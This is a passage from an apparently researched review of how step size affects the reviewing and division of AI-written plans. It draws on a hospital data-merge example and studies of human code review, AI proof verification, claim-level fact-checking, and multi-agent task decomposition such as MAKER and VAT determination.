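| 1, 3, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 819 | 4.94 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 1,122 | 5.06 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 3 | 1,180 | 5.01 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 7, 1, 1 | 1,797 | 5.05 | 6.58 |

Some review was clearly better than none, but in the writing experiment the five schedules with reviews scored within 0.2 points of one another, and each average had a standard error of 0.12 to 0.18. Late reviews produced almost the same quality as the best schedule and differed only in how much the simulated reviewer had to read. This supports the argument about reading effort but is only weak evidence about which schedule leads to better work.

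The differences were larger for the web pages. Three reviews right at the start did worse than late reviews (6.21 against 6.58), although Luo and Ding describe late reviews as the worst of the five schedules here. This suggests that reviews can come too early, but ten web pages are too few to put much weight on the exact ranking.

The experiments are also a weak test of the principle. Only the last schedule has a shorter gap after a longer one, and it first leaves the agent alone for seven stages, so we can't tell which of the two features did the harm. The schedule that Luo and Ding call uniform has gaps of 2, 3 and 3, which also satisfies their principle. They say the writing experiment's results inspired the principle, so that experiment is hardly independent confirmation.

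### Reviewing AI-written plans and completed runs

An analyst could also split work by the kind of information a person has to check. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions of an AI tool that divide the work differently. In the conversational version, the AI solves the whole task before the user can ask for changes. In the stepwise version, the user can intervene at each step and edit the AI's assumptions before seeing the resulting code. The phasewise version collects the whole task's assumptions in one place, organised by the relevant data columns, and gives the user an editable plan.

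For the hospital, the phasewise arrangement might put every assumption about the patient-number column on the same page. The old numbers in the laboratory files and the new ones in the patient table would then be next to each other, although the actions that use them are 34 entries apart. A stepwise review could miss the conflict even if the reviewer checked every assumption carefully. The versions differ in what they show as well as how much, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of step size.

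More recently, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) asked people to review AI-written plans for writing tasks. Some plans had a planted error: a missing, unnecessary or incorrect step, or steps in the wrong order. In one condition, participants also answered questions about the assumptions behind each step, to make them think before accepting the plan. This material would suit a study of step size, because a reviewer who sees one step at a time would have trouble noticing missing or misordered steps. But everyone saw the same plan for a given task, and the researchers hadn't designed the study to compare types of error, so they make no claims about which are harder to detect.

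*From Review to Reuse* (2026) looked at how people judge an AI agent's completed run from either a chat log or a workflow diagram. In one task, the agent read a set of existing reviews but didn't use them to filter out old ones before it updated a spreadsheet. Each action was fine on its own, so a person had to compare the two to see what was missing. Some participants checked the output, some checked the workflow, and others compared the two. The experiment varied the display but not the amount of work that people judged at once.

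Reviewers' impressions of a display can be misleading. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Measuring only time and confidence would have suggested that the display improved the reviews. In an earlier stage of the same research, looking closely at the agent's steps gave people useful context but could also make them too ready to trust the result.

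### The missing comparison

None of these experiments shows that people catch more flaws when they review the same material in smaller pieces. Di Biase and colleagues came closest to testing this and found no significant difference. Ought's judges caught most false claims, but there was no comparison group that read the whole argument. People do generally like working in smaller pieces, and often find them easier. Cheng and colleagues' workers preferred them, most of Zhou and colleagues' participants wanted intermediate checks, and the reviewers with two pull requests thought their code was better organised.

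Researchers still need to give reviewers the same flawed plan at several step sizes and count the flaws they miss. Some reviewers should see only their own step, as in Ought's experiment, others should read all the steps in order, as in the code review, and a third group should read the plan undivided. Comparing the three groups would show how much of the harm comes from the boundaries and how much from giving each step to a different person.

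Such an experiment would have to be larger than the code review, but it would still be feasible. Suppose the true miss rate is 24% for steps of 12 actions and 12% for steps of 6, as in the simple model. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 157 opportunities to catch a flaw at each step size, compared with 42 in each group of the code review. If every plan had ten local flaws, that would take at least 16 reviewers per step size. In practice it would take more, because some reviewers are better than others and some flaws are easier to see. Researchers would also need about the same number of opportunities to catch joint flaws, counted separately, because a smaller step could reduce one kind of miss while increasing the other.

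## Experiments with AI reviewers

An AI model can review the same material at every step size without remembering earlier reviews, provided the researcher starts a new session each time. This makes the comparison that is missing for human reviewers much easier to run with AI reviewers. The experiments so far mostly use mathematical work, or factual claims that a model checks against documents. Proofs resemble the hospital plan because later steps rely on earlier ones and a single wrong step can spoil the result. They are easier to review in one respect, because a proof usually includes references to the earlier results it uses, whereas nothing in the hospital plan shows that action 41 relies on the old patient numbers.

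### Checking a proof in smaller and smaller pieces

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested AI reviewers that reject a proof if any one of several reviews reports a serious flaw. They compared three versions:

- In the simple version, a model reviews the whole proof several times.
- In the vertical version, it reviews the proof once in chunks of at most k lines.
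- In the progressive version, it reviews the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on down to a minimum length. A proof drops out after any round that finds a flaw.

For the hospital plan, three progressive rounds would mean one review of all 60 actions, two reviews of 30 and four of 15.

Rejecting on a single report matters because a model often overlooks a flaw it can find. Suppose one review catches a flaw 30% of the time. At least one of twelve independent reviews would catch it 99% of the time, but a majority would catch it only 4% of the time. When Huang and colleagues added more reviews, majority voting made almost no difference, while rejecting on any reported flaw kept improving the results.

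Their largest test used 1,000 solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human graders had marked the solutions, and only those with full marks counted as correct. The reviewer was GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025.

| Outcome | One review of the whole proof | Progressive, up to seven reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted | 91.7% | 85.0% |
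| Flawed proofs rejected | about 66% | 81.6% |
| Balanced F1 | 0.768 | 0.833 |

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two shares above it, so it is high only if both are high. The 66% follows from the other two figures in its column. If half of all proofs were flawed, the share of accepted proofs that are correct would rise from 73% to 82%.

The reviews were far from independent. In a long enough proof, each line gets three reviews: as part of the whole, a half and a quarter. If each review had an independent 66% chance of catching a flaw, the progressive version would reject 96% of flawed proofs, but it rejected 82%. Reviewers seem to miss some flaws at every size, like the blind spots in the simple model.

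If seven independent reviews each accepted 91.7% of correct proofs, only 55% would pass all seven, but the progressive version accepted 85%. Either the reviewer objects less often to smaller pieces, or it objects to the same correct proofs each time.

Some of those objections were justified. Huang and colleagues manually examined proofs that the graders had marked correct but the progressive version had rejected.

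| Reviewer | Critical error that the graders missed | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For GPT-5-mini, 10 of 20 apparent false alarms pointed to real critical errors. If those 20 cases are typical, the model wrongly rejected only about 3% of the proofs marked correct. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, 1 of 20 pointed to a critical error. The researchers were judging their own method and could see what it had objected to, so they may have been somewhat generous to it.

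Qwen's balanced F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.79 with the progressive version, a much larger gain than GPT-5-mini's. But the score depends only on the verdict, so a reviewer that rejects a flawed proof for an unfounded reason gets the same credit as one that finds the flaw. Qwen made many unfounded objections, so some of its gain probably came from such rejections.

### Smaller pieces or simply more reviews

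In the progressive version, the model reviews each line more than once, so the gain could come from repetition or from the smaller pieces. Twelve reviews of the whole proof gave GPT-5-mini a balanced F1 of 0.87, slightly above the progressive version's 0.85, but used five times as many tokens. Qwen scored 0.77 with twelve whole-proof reviews and 0.79 with the progressive version, which used less than a third as many tokens. Part of the saving comes from dropping a proof once a round finds a flaw, which a series of whole-proof reviews could also do.

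The vertical version is a cleaner test because it assigns each line to a reviewer only once. Huang and colleagues report that, with small enough chunks, it found errors better than a single review of the whole proof, and that it improved as the chunks shrank. The size of the improvement varied between sets of problems.

However, each chunk reviewer also received the problem and the complete proof, and was told to check only the assigned chunk. The boundaries therefore divided the reviewers' attention but hid nothing from them. In the simple model, this corresponds to a very low b, the chance that a boundary hides a mismatch, which makes the finest split the best. Running the same test without giving chunk reviewers the full proof could show how much boundaries matter, but none of the three versions does this.

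A hospital could copy the arrangement by giving each reviewer the whole plan with four actions marked for checking. But 15 reviewers would then read 60 actions each, or 900 in total, which is a lot to ask of people. This is less of a problem for AI reviewers, since text a model reads costs much less than text it writes. Huang and colleagues count eight tokens of GPT-5-mini's input as equal to one token of its output.

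They also tested whether these reviews help a model improve its own proofs. On the six problems of the 2025 Olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 13 of 42 points without review, 17 when it revised its work after twelve whole-proof reviews, and 22 with progressive review. Most of the gap between 17 and 22 comes from one problem, on which the scores were 2 and 6. On another problem, the score was 6 without review and 4 with either kind of review. On a second set of problems, revision raised accuracy overall but made some correct solutions incorrect. Needless corrections can therefore do damage, as assumed in the model of false alarms.

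### Research proofs, one deduction at a time

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) used much smaller steps and harder proofs. AI systems had written the 21 proofs for research questions in the FirstProof challenge, and mathematicians had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid.

In Sun's method, an AI agent splits a proof into the smallest deductions it can and labels them all "open". It then writes out each deduction in more detail and lists what it takes from the proof, what it takes from outside mathematics and what is trivial. It may label a deduction "verified" only if it has a proof or a precise source for every outside result. To label one "flawed", it must name the exact fault and then reconsider whether the fault is real. The proof passes if the agent verifies every deduction, and fails if the agent confirms a flaw or makes no progress in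 five more attempts.

Sun compared this agent with three simpler reviewers. The numbers are averages over three trials. A rejection counted only if the reviewer also located a faulty step.

| Reviewer | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
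| Codex 5.4 with the strict step-level method | 8 | 10 |

Whole-proof review with Codex caught 8 of the 10 flawed proofs, and the strict method caught all 10 but failed to verify 3 valid ones. The methods differed on only two flawed proofs, and if they were equally good, the strict one would do better on both a quarter of the time. Sun's agent gave the same verdicts in all three trials, so randomness in the model is unlikely to explain the difference, but 10 proofs are too few to show how the agent would do on others.

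The most informative comparison for step size is between Codex reading the whole proof and Codex reading one sentence at a time. With single sentences, Codex rejected one more invalid proof and accepted between one and two more valid ones. Smaller steps therefore went with fewer false alarms, as they did in the code review experiment with people. If each step had a fixed false-alarm rate, smaller steps would have led to more false alarms, but both experiments involve only a handful of cases.

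The strict method caught an invalid proof that all three simpler reviewers missed, including the one that read single sentences. This probably has more to do with the method's records than with its step size. According to Sun, the proofs that escaped whole-proof review presented false mathematics, which the model didn't know well, in a form that looked rigorous. Isolating a false theorem doesn't help a reviewer that would accept it anyway, but requiring the reviewer to find a source for it might.

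The three valid proofs that failed all relied on unstated conventions. One assumed, as specialists do, that a certain group is linear, meaning that its elements can be written as matrices. The agent refused to assume this because the general definition doesn't guarantee it. The agent accepted the proof after Sun gave it the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions. A hospital reviewer could likewise wrongly reject an action because nobody wrote down that the laboratory closes at night. Better handoffs would prevent such false alarms, while larger steps would help only if the missing fact appeared somewhere in the plan.

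Sun's results can't be attributed to a single step size, because the agent split hard deductions further as it went. Splitting this way fits the earlier suggestion to use short steps where flaws are hard to see, and nobody has to know in advance where those places are.

Another result weakens the case for splitting. When Sun gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each whole proof and asked it to find flaws or serious gaps, it judged all 21 correctly. Sun suspects that Gemini's training data included public discussions of these problems. His own agent could have found the same discussions through web searches, so he discarded and repeated any run whose logs showed that it had. If he is wrong about Gemini, a better model or a better question worked as well as the whole step-by-step procedure.

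### Checking a solution while a model writes it

*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* varies step size more systematically, but for a different purpose. In its method, VG-Search, one model (the writer) works on several solutions to a mathematics problem, and another (the checker) scores them every g paragraphs. VG-Search keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions. The writer extends each by g − 1 paragraphs without a check, then writes several versions of the next paragraph, and the checker scores each version. The checker scores after every paragraph if g is 1, and scores only finished solutions if g is the length of a solution.

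The researchers tried three pairs of models on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems.

| Writer | Size of checker (parameters) | Best g among 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the strongest writer | 1.5 billion | 3, with medium or large computing budgets |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7 billion | 2, with medium or large budgets |
| Llama-3.2-3B, without special training in mathematics | 1.5 billion | 1 |

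A weak writer makes mistakes often, so it benefits from frequent checks. This agrees with the simple model, in which a careless planner needs smaller steps. With the strongest writer, checking every third paragraph gave about 88% correct answers, compared with 87.5% for checking every paragraph, and used roughly a quarter of the computing.

The researchers then chose g separately for each level of difficulty, using 250 other problems. With 64 solutions per problem, this gave 90.1% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for a standard search that checks every paragraph and 87.6% for checking only finished solutions. It also used about half as much computing. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the reduction in computing.

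The effect of difficulty is less clear. Within MATH, harder problems needed more frequent checks, and at small budgets g often had to be 1 or 2 to keep accuracy close to its level with constant checking. But on 90 problems from AIME, a more difficult competition, all three pairs tended to do better with less frequent checks at medium and large budgets. One explanation in the paper is that the checker's scores are less reliable on AIME. If so, harder material needs smaller steps only while the reviewer can still judge them.

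The larger checker, used after every second paragraph, reached a higher peak accuracy than the small checker used after every paragraph, but the small checker did better with a small budget. A hospital that can afford only one kind of reviewer faces a similar choice between an expert who reads larger steps and a novice who reads single actions.

The comparison with plan review is limited because the checker here chooses among candidates and doesn't certify any of them. A checker that rated every solution 20 points too high would still pick the right one, but a hospital that relied on its scores would approve bad plans. A solution can also reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, and the accuracy figures wouldn't show this. Finally, the models are small and date from 2024, so the specific values of g are unlikely to hold for current models, although the dependence on the writer's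 ability may well hold.

### Showing the reviewer only what a step relies on

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) tested a way to reduce how many earlier steps a reviewer must keep in mind. For each step of a mathematical solution, a model first picks out the premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify that step. The reviewer then judges the step with only those premises in view.

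A model first checks each step by itself for calculation mistakes, then checks whether it follows from its premises. Finally, a program traces the links between steps and marks any step that is sound in itself but rests on a faulty one. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error. It differs from a joint flaw because the earlier step is faulty by itself. Only the second check could catch the conflict between actions 7 and 41, and only if someone had listed action 7 as a premise of action 41.

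This method was 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate at identifying errors than a reviewer who saw the question and all previous steps. Both used the same step size, so the gain came from removing material that the step didn't need. This suggests that a short, well-chosen handoff can be better than a complete one for plan review.

The method depends on finding the premises. GPT-4o found 94% of them in solutions to grade-school problems and 90% in solutions to competition problems, and Llama 3.1 70B found 98% and 97%. These are good results, but a missed premise hides the kind of link that causes joint flaws. In a plan with 120 dependencies, a model that finds 97% of them would overlook about four, and one that finds 90% would overlook twelve. Unstated dependencies, like the one on the old patient numbers, are probably harder to find than those in a school problem.

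Mukherjee and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini about each pair of steps separately. In all three groups of solutions they tested, it found fewer premises this way than when it listed all the premises of a step at once. In one group, it found 54% instead of 87%. Comparing all 1,770 pairs of actions in the hospital plan would be a lot of work, and this result suggests that a weak reviewer might also do it badly.

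### Claims that change meaning when cut out

Automated fact-checking has produced much evidence on splitting. Many systems divide a text into short claims, check each against documents, and accept the text only if the documents support every claim. An "atomic" claim contains a single fact and is similar to a basic action in a plan.

A claim can mislead when it is taken out of its text. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson, which says that she won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. On its own, the claim reads "Ann Jansson won a medal", and a document about a different Ann Jansson appears to confirm it. The name is ambiguous in the same way as "patient number" in the hospital plan.

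Gunjal and Durrett measured the effect on 726 claims from AI-written biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A judgement counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on a document about the right person. A small specialised checker judged 68.7% of the atomic claims correctly, and 73.4% to 76.2% after a language model added context to them, depending on the method. For claims that the documents didn't support, accuracy rose from 22.4% to between 31.9% and 38.8%, so the checker still accepted most of them. The gap would be smaller for ordinary texts, where names are rarely so ambiguous.

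Too much context causes a different problem. Suppose a model expands the claim "the album was released in 2018" to "the compilation album was released in 2018". A source that confirms the date without mentioning that the album is a compilation no longer supports the whole claim, so a checker may reject a correct date. Gunjal and Durrett found that 1.7% to 9.6% of claims had this problem, depending on how the model added context. They recommend adding just enough context to make clear what the claim is about, and call the result a molecular fact.

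Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 segments that a model had split into claims, including slight changes of meaning in five. Correcting the claims barely changed the overall scores, and none of the splits left anything out, so this is probably a minor concern when the splitting is careful. Plans have the advantage that they can be divided without changing the wording.

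### Each checker has its own best claim size

In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) built claims with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 facts by repeatedly joining pairs, and also split some single facts further. They gave the claims to three small models to verify. When the models could look up documents, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was most confident with single facts, an older 7-billion-parameter one with two facts, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained for fact-checking with four.

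So an intermediate size was best for two of the three checkers. But this result is about confidence, which Lu and colleagues define as the gap between the probabilities the checker gives to "true" and "false". Confidence correlated with accuracy across their tests (0.88), but a checker can still be confident and wrong.

They next trained a system to decide when to split a claim further, and rewarded it when the checker became more confident. On claims from the search engine Perplexity that contained two or four facts, accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points. On four-fact claims from ChatGPT, the checker was more confident than with any of four existing splitting methods, but less accurate. When it could look up documents, it was right 65% of the time, compared with 81% to 89% with the other methods. An AI planner that learned from a reviewer's reactions how to split its plans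 could likewise make the reviewer more confident but less accurate.

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) points out that studies disagree on whether splitting claims helps. Lu and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that splitting helps weak checkers more than strong ones, because it gives them simpler claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims into two to four facts made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for smaller specialised checkers, while multiplying the cost by two to four.

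*CREDENCE* (2026) describes how splitting a claim can help a weaker checker. An 8-billion-parameter model judged a medical claim with three parts, one of which gave the wrong direction for a change in nerve cells. The evidence for the other two parts outweighed the contradiction, so the model accepted the claim. When it judged the parts separately, it caught the mistake. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also found that leaving compound claims whole repeatedly caused errors, because the checker accepted them on partial evidence.

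Splitting helps less when the evidence doesn't match the pieces. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested this on a set of rumours. The F1 score rose by about 0.06 when each part of a claim came with its own evidence, but hardly changed when every part came with the evidence for the whole claim. On another set of claims, adding parts without their own evidence or labels lowered the score by about 0.07. For a hospital, this is a reason to give the reviewer of each step the inputs that step uses, which agrees with the results on premises.

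Some ways of splitting can also distract a checker. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), dividing claims about numbers into yes-or-no questions made a model's verdicts worse, because some questions led it towards side issues. When the model reasoned about the whole claim several times, it already covered the claim's different aspects, so splitting had little to add. Similarly, GPT-5-mini did about as well with twelve reviews of a whole proof as with reviews of progressively smaller pieces.

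### How much the reviewer's strength matters

Smaller steps lower the miss rate more for some reviewers than for others. A reviewer that already catches nearly every flaw in the whole text has little to gain, which may be why splitting claims didn't help GPT-4. Splitting also doesn't help with flaws that a reviewer can't recognise. The benefit should be largest for flaws that a reviewer can recognise but often overlooks.

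A reviewer's strength is therefore relative to the task. GPT-5-mini is newer than GPT-4, but it still caught more flaws when it reviewed Olympiad proofs in pieces than whole. As models improve, they will probably be able to review a given plan in larger steps, but they may also write longer and harder plans.

Weaker models tended to gain more from progressive review, but they also wrongly rejected more correct proofs. If a hospital used a model like Qwen and rejected its plan whenever the model reported a flaw, it would spend much of its time on unfounded objections. It could ask a stronger reviewer to confirm each objection before changing the plan. Sun's agent had a similar confirmation step, although the same model both raised and checked the objections.

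The evidence for intermediate sizes comes from VG-Search and the small fact-checkers, and neither result is a count of missed flaws in a finished text. The evidence for fine steps is more direct, at least for proofs, but the chunk reviewers in those experiments could still read the whole proof, which removes most of the disadvantage of small steps. An AI reviewer with room for the whole plan should probably receive all of it, with a small part marked for checking. If the plan is too long for that, the reviewer again depends on handoffs, and leaving out a few words can mislead a checker, as it did with the biographies.

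## Experiments on dividing the work itself among AI agents

The strongest case for very small steps comes from AI agents that carry out a task instead of reviewing a plan. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that gives each agent a single move of a puzzle. It made more than a million moves in a row without a mistake.

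### One agent per move

The puzzle is Towers of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks has to go from the first of three pegs to the third. Only one disk can move at a time, and it can't go on top of a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. According to earlier work that Meyerson and colleagues cite, leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks and almost never with more.

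For each move, MAKER does the following:

1. It gives a new agent the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The agent replies with the next move and the position that results.
2. It discards the reply if the format is wrong or the reply is too long.
3. It asks more agents the same question until one answer has k more votes than any other.
4. It passes the winning position to the agents for the next move.

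Discarding overlong or incorrectly formatted replies helps because they often come from an agent whose reasoning has already gone wrong. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

Voting then removes most of the remaining mistakes. Suppose each agent is right with probability p, and every agent that is wrong gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The correct answer wins the vote with probability

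1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 0.999 and k is 3, the wrong answer wins about one vote in a billion. The 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, so the chance of finishing it without a mistake is about 99.9%. If k were 2, the chance would be about 35%.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and k = 3. Every move was correct. This was a single run, but it agrees with the formula's prediction.

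The formula also assumes that agents make mistakes independently. In a preliminary test on 10,000 random positions, the model got no position wrong twice. During the full run, however, the first two agents were both wrong more often than chance would predict, unless the system discarded confused replies. On one move, which took 18 votes, some agents misread which end of a list was the top of a pile and chose the same illegal move. They wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so MAKER counted their replies as different answers, which split the votes for the mistake.

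### What larger steps cost

Meyerson and colleagues also worked out what would happen if each agent made m moves before the vote. Two answers count as the same only if they match exactly. An answer is completely correct with probability p^m. Its rival in the model is one particular answer with a single mistake, which has probability (1 − p)·p^(m−1). Added together, these come to

p^m + (1 − p)·p^(m−1) = p^(m−1),

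so the system needs 1/p^(m−1) answers on average to get one useful vote. Each answer costs m times as much as a single move, but there are only 1/m as many decisions to vote on, so those two effects cancel out. If one move costs c and the task has s moves, then

expected cost ≈ c·s·k / ((2p − 1)·p^(m−1)).

With k fixed, the cost therefore grows as p^−(m−1). The table shows this for the 20-disk puzzle with p = 0.99 and k = 3.

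| Moves per agent, m | Cost compared with m = 1 | Chance of no mistakes, same equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 34% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 99.9% |

Larger steps seem to raise the chance of success in these equations, because there are fewer votes to lose and the model includes only one rival in each vote. That improvement is probably not real, because an answer with m moves can have its one mistake in any of m places and so has at least m rivals. Including all of them brings the chance of success back to about 34% at every step size.

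The law therefore describes how step size affects the cost of reliability. With unlimited votes, large steps would work as well as small ones. The cost advantage of single moves is also small, since groups of ten cost only about 10% more. If p is 0.999, which is closer to what the model achieved, groups of a hundred cost about 10% more.

Two features of the law limit what it implies for review. First, it assumes p stays the same however much an agent has to do, although Meyerson and colleagues argue for small steps partly because agents become less reliable as their text gets longer. Second, the cost rises steeply because long answers must match exactly, but two people reviewing a step of 12 actions can agree that a date format is wrong without writing identical reports.

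### What the puzzle supplied

Towers of Hanoi gave the agents several things that a real plan often lacks.

| What the agents had | In the hospital plan |
|---|---|
| A given definition of a step: one move | The plan lists 60 actions, but nobody has shown that these are the right units |
| A correct strategy in every prompt | Whether the strategy works is part of what the review has to find out |
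| One right answer for each move | There are several sound ways to merge two sets of patient records |
| A handoff that fits in a line: the position of 20 disks | The state of two sites' databases doesn't fit in a line, and the sheet for action 41 left out which patient numbers it meant |

Having one right answer matters because voting works only if the agents who are right agree. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five answers improved results by only 2 percentage points on programming problems and 0.5 points on tasks that involve calling software functions. Many different programs can be correct, so the votes for correct ones were split. In the hospital, one agent might keep the old patient numbers and another might issue new ones with a list matching them to the old ones. Either approach would work, but a plan might fail if it used the first in action 7 and the second in action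 41.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a strategy from having the insight to devise one, and say that they tested only the first. In a preliminary experiment, however, they let agents propose how to split a problem and vote on the proposals. With enough votes, this system always multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly, and it reached 95% accuracy with six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that agents can find the steps themselves, although a multiplication problem has only one right answer.

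### The attention tax and the handoff tax

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models two effects that MAKER's cost law leaves out. In the model, agents become less reliable as their context grows, and they can lose information when one hands over to another. Anchan and Sen express unreliability as a loss, −ln(probability of success), so that the losses of successive steps can be added. For small risks, the loss is almost equal to the probability of failure.

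The *attention tax* at a step is the extra loss of an agent that has its full history in view, compared with a new agent that starts from a short summary. The *handoff tax* is the extra loss from having a summary instead of the full history, after allowing for the benefit of having less to read.

The crossover theorem covers the case where a new agent takes over after every step. If the attention tax eventually rises above the handoff tax, there is a unique task length from which dividing the work is always better. If it never does, a single agent is at least as good at every length. An agent whose accuracy doesn't fall as its text grows has no attention tax to avoid, so dividing its work can't help.

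Dividing the work can reduce losses even when handing off after every step does not, although the theorem might suggest otherwise. In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, an agent working alone eventually loses 0.2 per step. A new agent loses 0.037 on its first step and 0.053 on its second, and each handoff adds 0.204. Handing off after every step therefore loses 0.241 per step, but handing off after every two steps loses 0.147 per step.

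| How often a new agent takes over | Long-run loss per step |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.200 |
| After every step | 0.037 + 0.204 = 0.241 |
| After every two steps | (0.037 + 0.053 + 0.204) / 2 = 0.147 |

In this example, giving each agent one step never beats having a single agent do the whole task, but giving each agent two steps does whenever the task has at least 28 steps. The advantage takes that long to appear because a single agent also has little to read at the start. For very long tasks, the best size is six steps per agent. More generally, when the single agent's loss levels off, some chunk size will beat it on a long enough task if the total attention tax that a new agent avoids over its whole run is greater than one handoff tax.

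If the loss instead rises linearly as text accumulates, the best number of steps per agent in a long task is √(2h/a), where h is the handoff tax and a is the attention tax that each further step adds. This formula has the same square-root form as the one for the best step size when reviewing a chain, with lost information in place of hidden mismatches.

MAKER can use single steps because almost nothing important is lost at each handoff. In a run of a million moves, a one-in-a-million chance of losing something important at each handoff would reduce the chance of success to about 35%, even if every vote were correct.

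### A test with ledgers

Anchan and Sen tested their model on a bookkeeping task using gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. An agent had to keep a running balance through a list of transactions, some of which referred to earlier ones by number only. Either one agent handled the whole ledger, or a new agent took over after every five transactions with a note from the previous agent.

| Transactions in the ledger | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, new agent every five |
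|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The experiment used 100 ledgers of each length. The single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from about 3% when it had little text in view to about 71% when it had the most. Based on separate measurements of the two taxes, the model predicted that dividing the work would do better than a single agent on ledgers of ten or more transactions. It did better at all three lengths tested, but none was below ten, so the experiment doesn't show where the advantage begins. The experiment also tried only one chunk size, five, so it can't show that five was better than one or twenty.

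Anchan and Sen estimated the handoff tax at 0.036, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so it could have been zero. It may have been small partly because they told agents exactly what to write in the note: the balance, every amount on hold and the last twelve transactions. Reversals referred back at most twelve transactions, so a note that followed the instructions contained everything the next agent would need. The person who wrote the sheet for action 41 had no such instructions and didn't know that patient numbers would matter.

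An attention tax can show up in some kinds of failure and not others. In an earlier test of the same model, Anchan and Sen put irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. With about 63,000 tokens of this text, the model got the arithmetic wrong 6% of the time, much the same as without any. But it left out the required answer line 25.5% of the time, up from 0%. A reviewer's miss rate may likewise rise with step size for some kinds of flaw and stay flat for others, in which case one measured miss rate wouldn't be enough to choose a step size.

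### Five decisions about a tax

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) compares several step sizes directly. Each case is a sale, often across a border, and the agents must work out how value added tax applies to it. This takes five decisions: what kind of goods or services were sold, which country's rules apply, what the rate is, whether the sale is exempt, and whether the seller or the buyer has to account for the tax. The last decision depends on the other four.

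Santos changed only how many workers shared the five decisions, keeping the same model, tools, checks and instructions for each decision. A control program passed each worker's results to the next and asked for another attempt if a result failed a check. Each arrangement handled 40 invented cases with known answers, repeating every case five times.

| Workers | How they divided the decisions | Correct | Tokens per case |
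|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five together | 72% | 11,317 |
| 2 | Goods and country; rate, exemption and who accounts for the tax | 83% | 14,590 |
| 3 | Goods; country; the other three together | 83% | 13,591 |
| 5 | One decision each | 77% | 15,845 |
| 1, without the control program | All five together | 75.5% | 11,899 |

Santos had suggested that accuracy might peak at an intermediate size. Under a criterion set beforehand, support required at least one middle arrangement to beat both the single worker and the five workers, by margins whose 95% intervals excluded zero. Both middle arrangements met this standard against the single worker, but neither met it against five workers. Two workers led five by 6 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 12.5. Santos therefore reports the hypothesis as unsupported, although the results have the predicted shape, and estimates that a follow-up would need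 about 90 cases.

The kind of mistake changed with the number of workers. For each wrong case, Santos recorded the first decision that went wrong. With one worker, that was the country in 23 of 56 wrong cases and the last decision in the other 33. With five workers, it was the last decision in 39 of 46 wrong cases, and the worker making that decision had to combine four results from the others. It was the last decision in only 19 cases with two workers and 17 with three. This looks like the trade-off between local and joint flaws, but the last decision also went wrong often when one worker could see everything, so handoffs can't be the only cause.

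Some of the advantage of the middle arrangements may come from using more text. Santos gave the agent without a control program longer instructions and worked examples, which brought its token use to within 10% of the two-worker arrangement. The agent then got 76.5% right. The interval for the remaining 6.5-point gap again included zero.

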